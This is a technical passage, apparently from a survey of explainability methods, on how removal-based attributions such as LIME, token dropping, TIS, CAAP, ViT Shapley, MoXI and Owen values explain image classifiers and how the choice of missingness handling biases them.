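Attention rollout and relevance propagation explain a prediction without changing the image. Removal-based methods remove a region, run the model again and measure how much the prediction changes. They don't need access to the model's internals, but they need a way to make a region absent, which most image classifiers don't have.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed one of the best-known removal methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It explains one prediction in four steps:

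1. Divide the image into superpixels with any standard segmentation algorithm.
2. Make many altered copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels switched off. An off superpixel becomes flat grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output for the class.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts these outputs from which superpixels were on, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original image.

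The last step finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z'} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ lists its superpixels as 1 (on) or 0 (off), $f(z)$ is the model's output, and $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original image $x$. Each superpixel's weight in $w$ is its score. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a small number of superpixels (ten in Ribeiro and colleagues' example) and fits weights only for those.

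The regions' weights depend on the width σ. In the earlier example of boat and water, the four possible copies have outputs of 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. If all four count equally and the linear model includes a constant term, each region gets a weight of 0.45, the same as its Shapley value. If σ is so small that the copy with both regions missing hardly counts, each region's weight is close to 0.1, its leave-one-out score.

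Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fit poorly, and that some behaviour can't be traced to any one region of the image. For example, no superpixel explains why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". But LIME also assumes that greying out a superpixel is equivalent to removing it.

### Blacking out patches

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested this assumption on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the similarly sized vision transformer ViT-S. They trained both on ImageNet with only random crops and horizontal flips as data augmentation, so neither model had learned to handle blanked-out regions. They then removed 16 by 16 pixel patches from 10,000 validation images in three orders: random, most salient first, and least salient first. For both models, they ranked the patches using the saliency map of a standard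 ResNet-50. They blacked out the patches for the ResNet and deleted the corresponding tokens for the transformer.

When half the patches were blacked out, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. The network seemed to be responding to the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

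Jain and colleagues found the same problem when they filled the removed regions with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel instead. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but blur doesn't fully remove a region. The researchers could still roughly recognise what an image showed when all of it was blurred.

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) measured how removing patches affects a ResNet-50's accuracy. It also introduced layer masking, an alternative to fillers that tracks the outline of the hole through the network. At each layer, the method extends the visible part slightly into the hole so that the filters don't respond to an artificial edge, and it discards outputs that depend only on the hole. The table gives accuracy averaged over the whole removal process.

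| Removal method | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 18.1% | 34.0% | 58.2% |
| Grey | 24.0% | 37.4% | 62.1% |
| Layer masking | 57.7% | 48.4% | 70.3% |

With black or grey patches, removing random parts of the image did more damage than removing the most salient parts. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the shape of the removed area, because randomly scattered patches look like a maze or a crossword, while salient patches tend to form one block. With layer masking, removing the most salient parts did more damage than removing random parts, as expected.

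### LIME explanations on a convolutional network

LIME depends on the model's outputs for altered images, so any bias in those outputs affects its explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 altered copies per image and eight filler colours, and compared the highest-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. On the ResNet, explanations of the same prediction made with different filler colours agreed little more than random explanations would.

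The experiment also tested whether removing the highest-scoring patches changed the prediction, using four sets of scores: LIME scores from the model itself, from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, and from the other architecture, plus random scores. On the ResNet, all four sets changed predictions at about the same rate. On the vision transformer with dropped tokens, removing patches by the model's own scores changed predictions fastest, followed by the scores from the same architecture with a different seed. Using the ResNet's scores or random scores had little effect.

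The ResNet's LIME explanations may have been better than random even though the test didn't show it, because the test also blacked out patches. If black squares change the prediction wherever they are, even a perfect explanation would look no better than a random one. Jain and colleagues interpret the result the same way. When they retrained the ResNet with half the patches blacked out, the test did distinguish the four explanations, and the model's own did best. But the retrained network is a different model, so its explanations may not apply to the original.

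Balasubramanian and Feizi show that a poor removal method also makes explanations worse. They generated LIME explanations for 512 images using different removal methods, then tested every explanation by replacing its 20 highest-scoring patches with grey. Accuracy after removal was 70.1% for explanations made with black, 60.9% for grey and 33.4% for layer masking, where lower accuracy indicates a better explanation. Layer masking did best even though testing with grey should have favoured the explanations made with grey.

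### Dropping tokens

A vision transformer needs no filler because self-attention accepts any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues turned the patches into tokens, added the position vectors and then deleted the tokens for the removed region. If the region covers 60 of the 196 patches, 136 patch tokens and the class token enter the first layer. The remaining tokens keep their original positions. Covert and colleagues got the same effect by masking attention. They set the query–key scores for removed tokens to a large negative number, so that softmax gave those tokens practically no weight.

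When tokens were dropped, ViT-S still spread its predictions over the classes and often kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one, such as a sea slug instead of a flatworm. Jain and colleagues found a similar advantage when they removed people from 21,634 photographs in MS-COCO, a dataset with several labelled objects per image. The transformer's predictions for the other objects changed less than the ResNet's.

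This comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method, so Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for ViT-S. They found much less bias than in the ResNet, and dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the transformer itself.

LIME explanations made with dropped tokens don't vary with the filler colour, since there is no filler, but this consistency doesn't guarantee that they are correct. The test of removing the highest-scoring patches is better evidence of that, although it also relies on dropped tokens. Dropping tokens has other uses too. For example, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) drops one token at a time to find spurious regions.

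### Superpixel borders

Dropping tokens can remove only whole patches, and the edge of a superpixel usually cuts through several. Jain and colleagues dropped every token whose patch overlapped the region they wanted to remove, which removes too much. A 40-by-40-pixel square, for instance, can overlap 9 to 16 patches, depending on its position on the grid, so dropping them removes 1.4 to 2.6 times the intended area.

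In the photograph of the sailing boat, removing the hull would also remove a strip of water, because the patches along the waterline contain both. Those patches would be present only when both regions were kept, so neither region's score would measure the effect of that region alone.

In a test on images with more than 130 superpixels, Jain and colleagues removed 50 at a time and found that dropping tokens still greatly reduced the bias. However, removing random superpixels seemed to affect the transformer's predictions more than removing random patches, probably because the superpixels were larger on average. These tests show that the model can handle the larger missing regions, but they don't measure how much attribution is assigned to the wrong region.

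### The shape and position of a hole

A mask that exactly covers a pair of sunglasses still shows their shape, which a model could use to identify them. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether a ResNet-50 uses such clues by covering each object exactly, then cutting the mask into quarters and swapping them between opposite corners of the image. The rearranged mask covers the same amount of the image but reveals little of the object's shape. If accuracy is higher with the intact mask than with the rearranged one, the shape is helping the model.

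For classes with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks, covering the object in black or grey reduced accuracy much less than layer masking did. Someone who used a black mask to test whether the model could recognise sunglasses from the face alone would therefore overestimate its reliance on the face. The filler's colour can also have the opposite effect and cause errors. With black masks, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse.

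Balasubramanian and Feizi say that dropping tokens would make a transformer completely insensitive to the shape of a hole, but they tested sensitivity to shape only on convolutional networks. The claim seems too strong, because the remaining tokens keep their position vectors, which still show where the hole is, to the nearest patch. A model that has never seen missing tokens has had no reason to learn to use this information, but a model trained on masked images might. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that retrained classifiers can infer the class from the mask alone. For example, if an attribution method removes the object, and one class usually appears on the left and another on the right, the location of the hole is enough to predict the class.

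### Models that have never seen missing tokens

An image with half its tokens missing is also unlike anything in ordinary training. Jain and colleagues tested whether this mattered by retraining ViT-S with half the tokens dropped at random. The retrained model responded to missing patches in much the same way as the original, so they concluded that vision transformers don't need retraining to handle missing patches.

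Covert and colleagues warn that a model may not make sensible predictions for partial images, which differ from the images it was trained on. They found that training with random masking is important for handling partial images properly, so they fine-tune a copy of the model, called a surrogate, on masked images before estimating Shapley values.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found a case where masking attention barely helped. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on three sets of medical images and compared how often it predicted each class before and after they removed patches at random. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class frequencies,

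$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{masked}}(c)}{p_{\text{complete}}(c)}$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of images that the model assigns to class $c$. A bias of zero means that removing patches doesn't change the overall frequencies.

On one of the datasets, the bias was 0.170 with black patches, 0.150 with attention masking and 0.097 with patches in the dataset's average colour. For scale, suppose a model normally predicts "healthy" and "tumour" equally often. With natural logarithms, a bias of 0.170 would mean that 78% of its predictions fell into one class after masking, and 0.150 would mean 77%. Retraining on masked images reduced the bias to 0.027 or less on all three datasets, which in this example would put at most 62% of predictions in one class.

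These results are hard to reconcile with those for ViT-S. The experiments used different model sizes, images and numbers of classes, and Sridhar and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the architecture and the variety of the data. Anyone who uses token dropping on a new model should therefore check for this bias first.

Sridhar and colleagues also propose a remedy called MCal, which needs less computation than retraining. It leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its class scores, trained to make the prediction for a masked image match the one for the complete image. With a separate correction for each amount of masking, the bias fell to 0.009. MCal can correct a general drift towards "healthy", but it can't recover information the network has already lost, because two masked images with the same class scores always receive the same correction.

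### Transformer Input Sampling

*Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIS, an attribution method based on dropping tokens. TIS uses the model's activations to select which patches to keep together, whereas LIME switches regions off at random.

TIS starts from the same kind of feature maps as Grad-CAM but takes them from every layer, which gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 maps in ViT-B/16. It groups similar maps into 1,024 clusters and averages each cluster. For each average map, it keeps the 98 tokens with the highest values, drops the other 98 and records the model's probability for the class. A patch's score is the average probability over the runs that included it:

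$$\text{TIS}_c(i) = \frac{\sum_j M_{ij}\, w_{j,c}}{\sum_j M_{ij}}$$

$M_{ij}$ is 1 if run $j$ included patch $i$ and 0 if not, and $w_{j,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ in that run. Every run uses 98 patch tokens, so input length can't explain differences between the scores. But a patch of water that usually appears in the same runs as the boat will also score high, even if it doesn't affect the prediction. LIME's linear model separates such regions better because LIME switches them on and off independently.

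Englebert and colleagues tested TIS on 5,000 ImageNet images by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. With black as the filler, TIS scored 0.40 on ViT-B/16, and the best of ten other methods scored 0.32. With blur, Integrated Gradients rose from 0.10 to 0.38 and came first, while TIS fell to 0.28. TIS doesn't use fillers to make its map, but the test does, and the choice of filler can change which method scores highest.

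In the pointing game, TIS hit the object in 82.3% of images, compared with 85.5% for the best method. TIS needs up to 1,024 runs per image, though Englebert and colleagues report good results with 128. It also can't be applied directly to hierarchical models such as Swin.

### CAAP

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) describes CAAP, a method that intervenes on tokens inside the network because both simple ways of testing a patch have a weakness. Deleting one patch may have little effect when other patches contain the same evidence, as with the leave-one-out scores for boat and water. Inserting one patch into a blank image is also uninformative, because the model normally processes a patch together with its surroundings.

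CAAP first runs the model on the photograph and on a plain white image, and stores the activations from both. To score a patch, it starts with the white image's activations and replaces those of the patch and its eight neighbours with the ones from the photograph. It does this in the first two thirds of the layers (through layer 16 of a 24-layer model). The class token and the replaced tokens then continue through the remaining layers, and the resulting probability of the class is the patch's score. All patches can share one additional pass through the network if each has its own class token.

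The cut-off at two thirds is a compromise between gathering enough evidence for the class in the patch and keeping out information from the rest of the scene. Izadi and colleagues found that tokens on an object attend increasingly to other tokens on the same object up to the middle layers, and then more to the background.

The table compares CAAP with nine other methods on ImageNet. It gives the insertion area minus the deletion area, in percentage points, and the share of hits in the pointing game.

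| Model | CAAP: insertion − deletion | Best other method | CAAP: hits | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 22.8 | 73.4% | 53.1% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 74.2% | 56.3% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 28.5 | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 35.8 | 82.8% | 70.3% |

CAAP was best on three of the four models by each measure, and although it scored fewer hits than the best method on DINOv2, the difference was within the margin of error. It also did better than inserting or deleting the same 3 by 3 blocks of patches in the image itself, which suggests that using the internal activations helps. The nine methods did not include TIS, so these results don't show whether CAAP or TIS is better.

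The white image still serves as a filler, but changing it to black, noise or the dataset's average colour made little difference to the insertion and deletion scores. Interpreting a high score is harder, because by layer 16 a token contains information from many other patches. The score shows that the token held evidence for the class, but that evidence may not have come from the token's own patch. Darcet and colleagues found that some large models store information about the wider image in the tokens for background patches. If a model stored information about the boat in the token for a patch of empty sky, CAAP could give that patch a high score.

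## Shapley values over patches: ViT Shapley

TIS and CAAP test each patch in only certain contexts, such as together with half of the other patches or with its eight neighbours. The Shapley value averages a patch's effect over all contexts, so computing it exactly takes one model run for each of the 2¹⁹⁶ possible sets of patches, compared with 197 runs for leave-one-out scores. One can estimate the values from a sample of these sets or train a second network to predict them, as Covert and colleagues do in ViT Shapley.

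### Sampling orders of patches

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values follows their definition by adding patches to an empty image one at a time, in random order, and recording how much each changes the model's output. A single order takes about 196 runs of the model and gives one measurement per patch. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes averaging these measurements over a small sample of orders as the standard approach.

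The measurements can vary widely. In the earlier example of boat and water, the boat adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so each measurement is 0.35 away from the true value of 0.45. The typical error of an average over $m$ orders is $0.35/\sqrt{m}$, so reducing it to 0.01 takes 1,225 orders. If patches in a real image varied as much, the same precision would take about 240,000 runs.

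### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, estimates all the values together by regression. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the outputs for many partial images, but it uses the one weighting that produces Shapley values. For $d$ patches, it minimises

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} \mu(S)\Big(v(\text{none}) + \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i - v(S)\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

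subject to the scores $\phi_i$ adding up to v(all) − v(none). In the example, the two single-region sets have equal weight, so the boat and the water must get equal scores. These have to add up to 0.9, which gives 0.45 each.

The weights are largest for very small and very large sets. With 196 patches, the total weight of all sets of one patch is about 49 times that of all sets of 98 patches. KernelSHAP can't run the model on every set, so it draws a random sample in proportion to the weights and solves the regression for that sample.

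Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, studied how quickly the estimate converges. They found that nearly all of its error is random variation, not bias, and that halving the error takes about four times as many runs. They also proposed pairing each sampled set with its complement, so that a run on the boat alone comes with a run on everything except the boat. On four datasets of tabular and genetic data, pairing reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average. *Shapley Values* (2025) gave a proof that pairing helps.

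Covert and Lee's rule is to stop sampling when the largest standard deviation among the estimated scores is below a chosen fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Covert and colleagues set this fraction to 10% for a vision transformer on 100 photographs. Even with pairing, KernelSHAP took between 30 minutes and 2 hours per image, or roughly 300,000 to 1.2 million runs of the model.

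### The surrogate

As Sarpong and Commey note, KernelSHAP's correctness depends on the value function it receives. ViT Shapley therefore starts by training a model that can handle missing patches. This surrogate, $g$, is a copy of the original classifier $f$, fine-tuned on partial images $x_s$ to reproduce what the original predicts for the complete image $x$:

$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_s)\big)\Big]$$

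$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. Each training example keeps a random number of patches, with every number from 0 to 196 equally likely, and attention to the rest is masked. The targets are the original model's predictions, so training needs no labels.

Covert and colleagues compared this approach with several ways of removing patches without fine-tuning. Most methods worked well when less than a quarter of the image was missing, but when more was removed, the model's predictions moved away from those it made for the complete image. Fine-tuning kept them much closer. Blacking out the patches worked about as well as masking attention if the model had been fine-tuned on blacked-out images.

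### The explainer

The surrogate could supply the outputs for KernelSHAP, but every new image would still need many thousands of runs. ViT Shapley instead trains another vision transformer, the explainer, to take a complete image and output a score for every patch and every class in one pass. The explainer starts as a copy of the surrogate, with an extra attention layer and three fully connected layers in place of the classification layer. Each training step works as follows:

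1. Take a training image and draw 32 sets of patches with KernelSHAP's weights, pairing sets with their complements.
2. Run the surrogate on each set to get $v(s)$, its probability for the class.
3. Run the explainer once on the complete image to get the scores $\phi$.
4. Correct the scores so that they have the right total.
5. For each set, add the scores of the visible patches to $v(\text{none})$ and compare the result with $v(s)$. Adjust the explainer to reduce the squared difference.

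Steps 2 to 5 minimise the same squared error as KernelSHAP, averaged over many images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\big(v(s) - v(\text{none}) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in s}\phi_i(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

For any one image, this error is lowest when the scores are the exact Shapley values, so training pushes the explainer towards those values without calculating them. Thirty-two sets are too few to determine 196 scores for a single image, but the explainer can apply what it learns from one image to similar-looking images.

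The correction in step 4 spreads any missing or excess total evenly over the patches:

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i + \frac{1}{d}\Big(v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none}) - \sum_j \phi_j\Big)$$

For example, suppose the surrogate gives "boat" a probability of 0.95 for the complete image and 0.10 for the empty one, so the scores should add up to 0.85. If the explainer's scores add up to 0.654, each of the 196 patches gets another 0.001. The scores then satisfy conservation exactly, whether or not they are accurate.

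### What the error bound guarantees

Covert and colleagues proved that the loss limits how far the explainer's scores can be from the exact Shapley values $\phi^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\phi - \phi^*\big\|_2 \le \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact values, and $H_{d-1}$ is the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}$, about 5.85 for 196 patches. If the loss reaches its minimum, the error is zero. This justifies the training method and lets one choose between explainers by their loss on held-out images.

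The bound is little help in judging the accuracy of a particular map. It applies to the average over images and classes, so individual maps can be much worse. Nobody knows $\mathcal{L}^*$, because calculating it would require the exact Shapley values. The bound is also loose. If the loss were only 0.01 above its minimum, the bound would allow a distance of 0.34 between the two sets of scores. Spread evenly, that is an error of 0.024 per patch, yet the average score can't exceed 1/196, or about 0.005. Covert and colleagues consider the bound unappealing as a measure of accuracy.

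On 100 photographs, scores from ViT Shapley's explainer correlated at nearly 0.8 with fully converged KernelSHAP scores for the correct class, and at nearly 0.7 on average for the other classes. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 runs of the model to become as accurate as one pass of the explainer, or 40,000 with paired sampling. The explainer's remaining error still affected its results on the deletion test, where its area under the curve was 0.691, compared with 0.589 for the converged KernelSHAP scores (lower is better).

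### Comparison with other methods

Covert and colleagues tested ViT Shapley on three datasets: ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes), MURA (bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal), and Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds). They compared it with ten other methods, including RISE, which averages the model's output over thousands of randomly masked images. The table lists the areas under the insertion curve (higher is better) and deletion curve (lower is better) for some of these methods, and the time per image on ImageNette.

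| Method | ImageNette: insertion | ImageNette: deletion | MURA: insertion | MURA: deletion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 | – |
| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.692 | 11 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 | 276 ms |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 | 1,551 ms |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 | 810 ms |
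| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 | 8,213 ms |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 | 10 ms |

The insertion scores on ImageNette are hard to tell apart because even a random order scores 0.951. With large objects and only ten classes, the surrogate can classify the image from few patches. The deletion scores differ more, and ViT Shapley's are clearly the best on both datasets. On Pets it also has the best deletion score, 0.388 against 0.466 for the next best method, while RISE matches it on insertion.

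Insertion and deletion test only the order of the patches, so Covert and colleagues also tested whether the sizes of the scores were right. They removed random sets of patches and correlated the total score of each set with the resulting drop in the class probability. On MURA, the correlation was 0.707 for ViT Shapley and 0.646 for the next best method. On ImageNette, ViT Shapley's correlation of 0.711 was within the margin of error of several other methods.

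The differences were larger for classes other than the correct one. On ImageNette, ViT Shapley's correlation for these classes was 0.672, while the best other method reached 0.294 and most of the others were near −0.68. Covert and colleagues observe that the other methods often produce similar maps for every class. A map for "parachute" that highlights a golf ball has the wrong sign, because removing the ball makes "parachute" more likely.

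These tests favour ViT Shapley in one respect, because they process the partial images with the surrogate that also supplied the explainer's training targets. RISE and leave-one-out made their maps by blacking out pixels, which is not how the tests remove patches. Covert and colleagues therefore repeated the deletion test with a separate classifier, trained from the start on masked images, and ViT Shapley still did best. When they retrained a classifier on images with the highest-ranked patches removed, several methods beat ViT Shapley. They suspected that the shape of the removed region was revealing the class. When they retrained without position vectors, ViT Shapley again did best for small numbers of removed patches.

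*Gnothi Seauton* (2024) reran the comparison on ImageNette. ViT Shapley's insertion score was almost the same, at 0.984, but its deletion score was worse, at 0.812 instead of 0.691. It still beat all the older methods, the best of which scored 0.839 on deletion.

The 10 milliseconds per image exclude training. Training the explainer took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for MURA, on two graphics cards, and a new dataset or classifier needs a new explainer. KernelSHAP takes 30 minutes to 2 hours per image, so 19 hours of training saves time overall only after roughly 10 to 40 images. KernelSHAP is therefore faster for someone who wants to explain only a few predictions.

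### Does the surrogate behave like the original model?

ViT Shapley's scores describe the surrogate, so they explain the original model only if the two rely on the same features. Covert and colleagues checked the surrogate's accuracy on partial images and how far its predictions diverged from the original's predictions for complete ones, with good results. *Gnothi Seauton* also reports good results on ImageNette, where the surrogate was 99.39% accurate on masked images and the original was 99.44% accurate on complete ones.

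But two models can produce similar outputs for different reasons. The two classifiers that Bach and colleagues compared were almost equally good at recognising horses, yet one relied on a copyright mark. *Gnothi Seauton* raises the related concern that after a model is fully fine-tuned to make it explainable, the explanations may not apply to the original. A more direct check would be to edit complete images, for example by pasting in a copyright mark, and see whether the original and the surrogate respond alike.

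A second problem is that, even with a perfect surrogate, a patch can receive credit for making the missing patches easier to predict. Covert and colleagues show that the training loss is lowest when the surrogate outputs the original model's average prediction over all images that contain the visible patches. The surrogate's output therefore depends on what the missing patches probably showed.

Suppose that the original model outputs 1 for "boat" whenever a photograph contains water and 0 otherwise. Half of the photographs contain water, as do 90% of those with a boat. A perfect surrogate would then give v(none) = 0.5, v(boat) = 0.9, v(water) = 1 and v(both) = 1. The boat adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2, while the water's is 0.3. The map would therefore give the boat 40% of the credit for the prediction, even though the original model's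 output does not depend on the boat.

The same effect can make a model seem to use a shortcut that it doesn't. Covert and colleagues found that ViT Shapley often highlighted the sky in parachute pictures and the face of a man holding a tench (a kind of fish), and concluded that the classifier was prone to such confounders. They may be right, but the surrogate would learn to predict "parachute" from a patch of sky even if the original classifier relied only on the parachute. The maps alone therefore can't show whether the original uses the shortcut, but they are a good reason to test it on edited pictures.

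A classifier trained on masked images from the start needs no surrogate, so its attributions reflect how the classifier itself responds to partial images. Covert and colleagues trained one, and ViT Shapley again outperformed the other methods. This doesn't help with a model already trained without masking. AutoGnothi, the method in *Gnothi Seauton*, leaves such a model and its predictions unchanged and trains small side networks to act as surrogate and explainer, with about 98% fewer trainable parameters for the explainer. Its scores still depend on a trained surrogate.

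### BiCAM and the figure of 0.294

Su and Luo left ViT Shapley out of their test of BiCAM's faithfulness on the grounds that it "achieves only 0.294" on ImageNette. They don't say how they obtained this number. It is almost certainly the difference between ViT Shapley's insertion and deletion scores in the table above, 0.985 − 0.691 = 0.294. (The same number also appears in Covert and colleagues' results as the best rival's correlation for incorrect classes, but that isn't a score for ViT Shapley.)

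Su and Luo's measure has the same form. They remove patches least important first, then most important first, and subtract the area under the second curve from the area under the first. Removing the least important patches first produces the same partial images as an insertion curve, in reverse. But they black out the patches instead of using a surrogate, and they use all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of ten. Two older methods appear in both papers, so comparing their scores shows how much these differences matter.

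| Method | ImageNette, with surrogate | ImageNet, with black patches |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.058 | 0.269 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.188 | 0.340 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.294 | not tested |
| BiCAM | not tested | 0.382 |

Both older methods score much higher in Su and Luo's test. The surrogate recognises ImageNette pictures from so few patches that the probability stays high during deletion, which keeps the difference small for every method. Even the converged KernelSHAP scores reached only about 0.40. Su and Luo treat 0.294 as a poor result, but it was the best in Covert and colleagues' comparison, so it was not a fair reason for the exclusion.

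Su and Luo also had practical reasons, citing the 19 hours of training for each dataset and saying that the explainer could not scale to 1,000 classes. These are drawbacks for users, but BiCAM needs no training, so they could have compared the two methods with little computation by running BiCAM on ImageNette with the surrogate. Without such a test, the published results don't show which method is more faithful.

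### MoXI and redundant patches

Even exact Shapley values can be a poor guide to which patches to show together. If the boat and the water each score 0.45, a user who picks the two highest-scoring regions gets the same information twice. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) proposes MoXI, which chooses patches as a group. It starts with an empty image, adds the patch that gives the highest confidence on its own, then repeatedly adds the patch that raises confidence most given those already chosen.

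This amounts to adding two terms for each candidate patch $b$: what it contributes alone, and its interaction with the set $S$ chosen so far,

$$I(S,b) = f(S\cup\{b\}) - f(S) - f(\{b\}) + f(\varnothing)$$

where $f$ is the model's confidence. For boat and water, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.7, which cancels most of the 0.8 that the water contributes alone. Suppose that a flag on the mast gives only 0.2 by itself but 0.95 together with the boat. MoXI would choose the flag second, although the water scores four times as high alone.

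Ranking all 196 patches takes at most 19,306 runs, and finding the first eight takes 1,540. A second version of MoXI starts with the complete image and removes the patch whose absence lowers the confidence most. The two versions can highlight different regions. In a picture of a duck, the first chose patches of both the duck and the sea, while the second chose only the duck. *H-Sets* (2026) compares its method with only the version of MoXI that adds patches.

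Sumiyasu and colleagues tested a small vision transformer on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly. With only 4% of the patches visible, the model was right 90% of the time if MoXI chose them, compared with 25% for Shapley values, 4% for attention rollout and 2% for Grad-CAM. This result overstates MoXI's advantage, because MoXI selects patches by the model's confidence on partial images, which is nearly what the test measures. The Shapley values also came from a sampling size of only 200, so they may have been noisy. Eight patches that are enough for the model to recognise an object aren't necessarily the ones it relied on when it saw the whole picture.

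## Shapley values over superpixels: ShapBPT and other region hierarchies

ViT Shapley and MoXI score the squares of a fixed patch grid. Other methods calculate Shapley values for regions that follow image edges, which gives sharper maps and can take far fewer runs of the model. However, the choice of region boundaries changes the scores.

In the earlier example, a model could recognise the photograph by either the boat or the water, and each had a Shapley value of 0.45. Suppose we cut the water into left and right halves, either of which works as well as the whole. The boat's Shapley value falls to 0.33 and each half of the water gets 0.28, although the model and the photograph have not changed. The boat adds little once any water is present, and with three regions, some water comes before the boat in two thirds of all orders instead of half.

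The problem affects both small and large regions. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) search for the few most informative of 64 superpixels. They note that small regions can break up evidence that would be more stable at a coarser scale, while large regions can merge parts of the object with background and redundant material.

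### The Owen value

The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed the Owen value in 1977 for players who belong to groups. It averages a region's contribution over only those orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively. If the two halves of the lake form a group, the boat comes either before both or after both, so its score returns to 0.45 and each half of the lake gets 0.225.

For region $i$ in a group of $t$ regions, with $m$ groups in total, the formula is

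$$\Omega_i = \sum_{H}\sum_{S} \frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|H|}}\cdot\frac{1}{t\binom{t-1}{|S|}}\,\big(v(Q_H\cup S\cup\{i\}) - v(Q_H\cup S)\big)$$

$H$ runs over all sets of other groups, $Q_H$ contains every region in those groups, and $S$ runs over all sets of other regions in $i$'s own group.

The choice of groups still matters. Take three regions of the sailing boat photograph, the hull (a), the sail (b) and the water (c), with these outputs for "boat":

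- v(a) = 0.3, v(b) = 0.2, v(c) = 0.1
- v(ab) = 0.8, v(ac) = 0.5, v(bc) = 0.3
- v(abc) = 0.9

The table shows what each region adds in each of the six possible orders.

| Order | Hull adds | Sail adds | Water adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, sail, water | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sail, hull, water | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Water, hull, sail | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Water, sail, hull | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hull, water, sail | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
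| Sail, water, hull | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The Shapley value averages all six rows. If the hull and the sail form a group, the Owen value averages only the first four, because the water comes between them in the last two. If the hull is grouped with the water instead, the Owen value averages a different four rows.

| | Hull | Sail | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.467 | 0.317 | 0.117 |
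| Owen value, hull and sail grouped | 0.475 | 0.325 | 0.100 |
| Owen value, hull and water grouped | 0.475 | 0.300 | 0.125 |

Every row adds up to 0.9, so all three satisfy conservation. The water gets its largest value when it shares a group with the hull, because that grouping keeps the one order in which the water adds 0.2. The differences are small here, but more runs of the model would not remove them, because methods that group the regions differently estimate different quantities.

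### Merging pixels into a tree

Groups can contain smaller groups, forming a tree with the whole image at the top and single pixels at the bottom. The Partition Explainer in the SHAP software library builds such a tree by cutting the image in half across its longer side, then cutting each half in the same way. The cuts don't depend on what the image shows, so it may take many of them to separate a boat from the lake.

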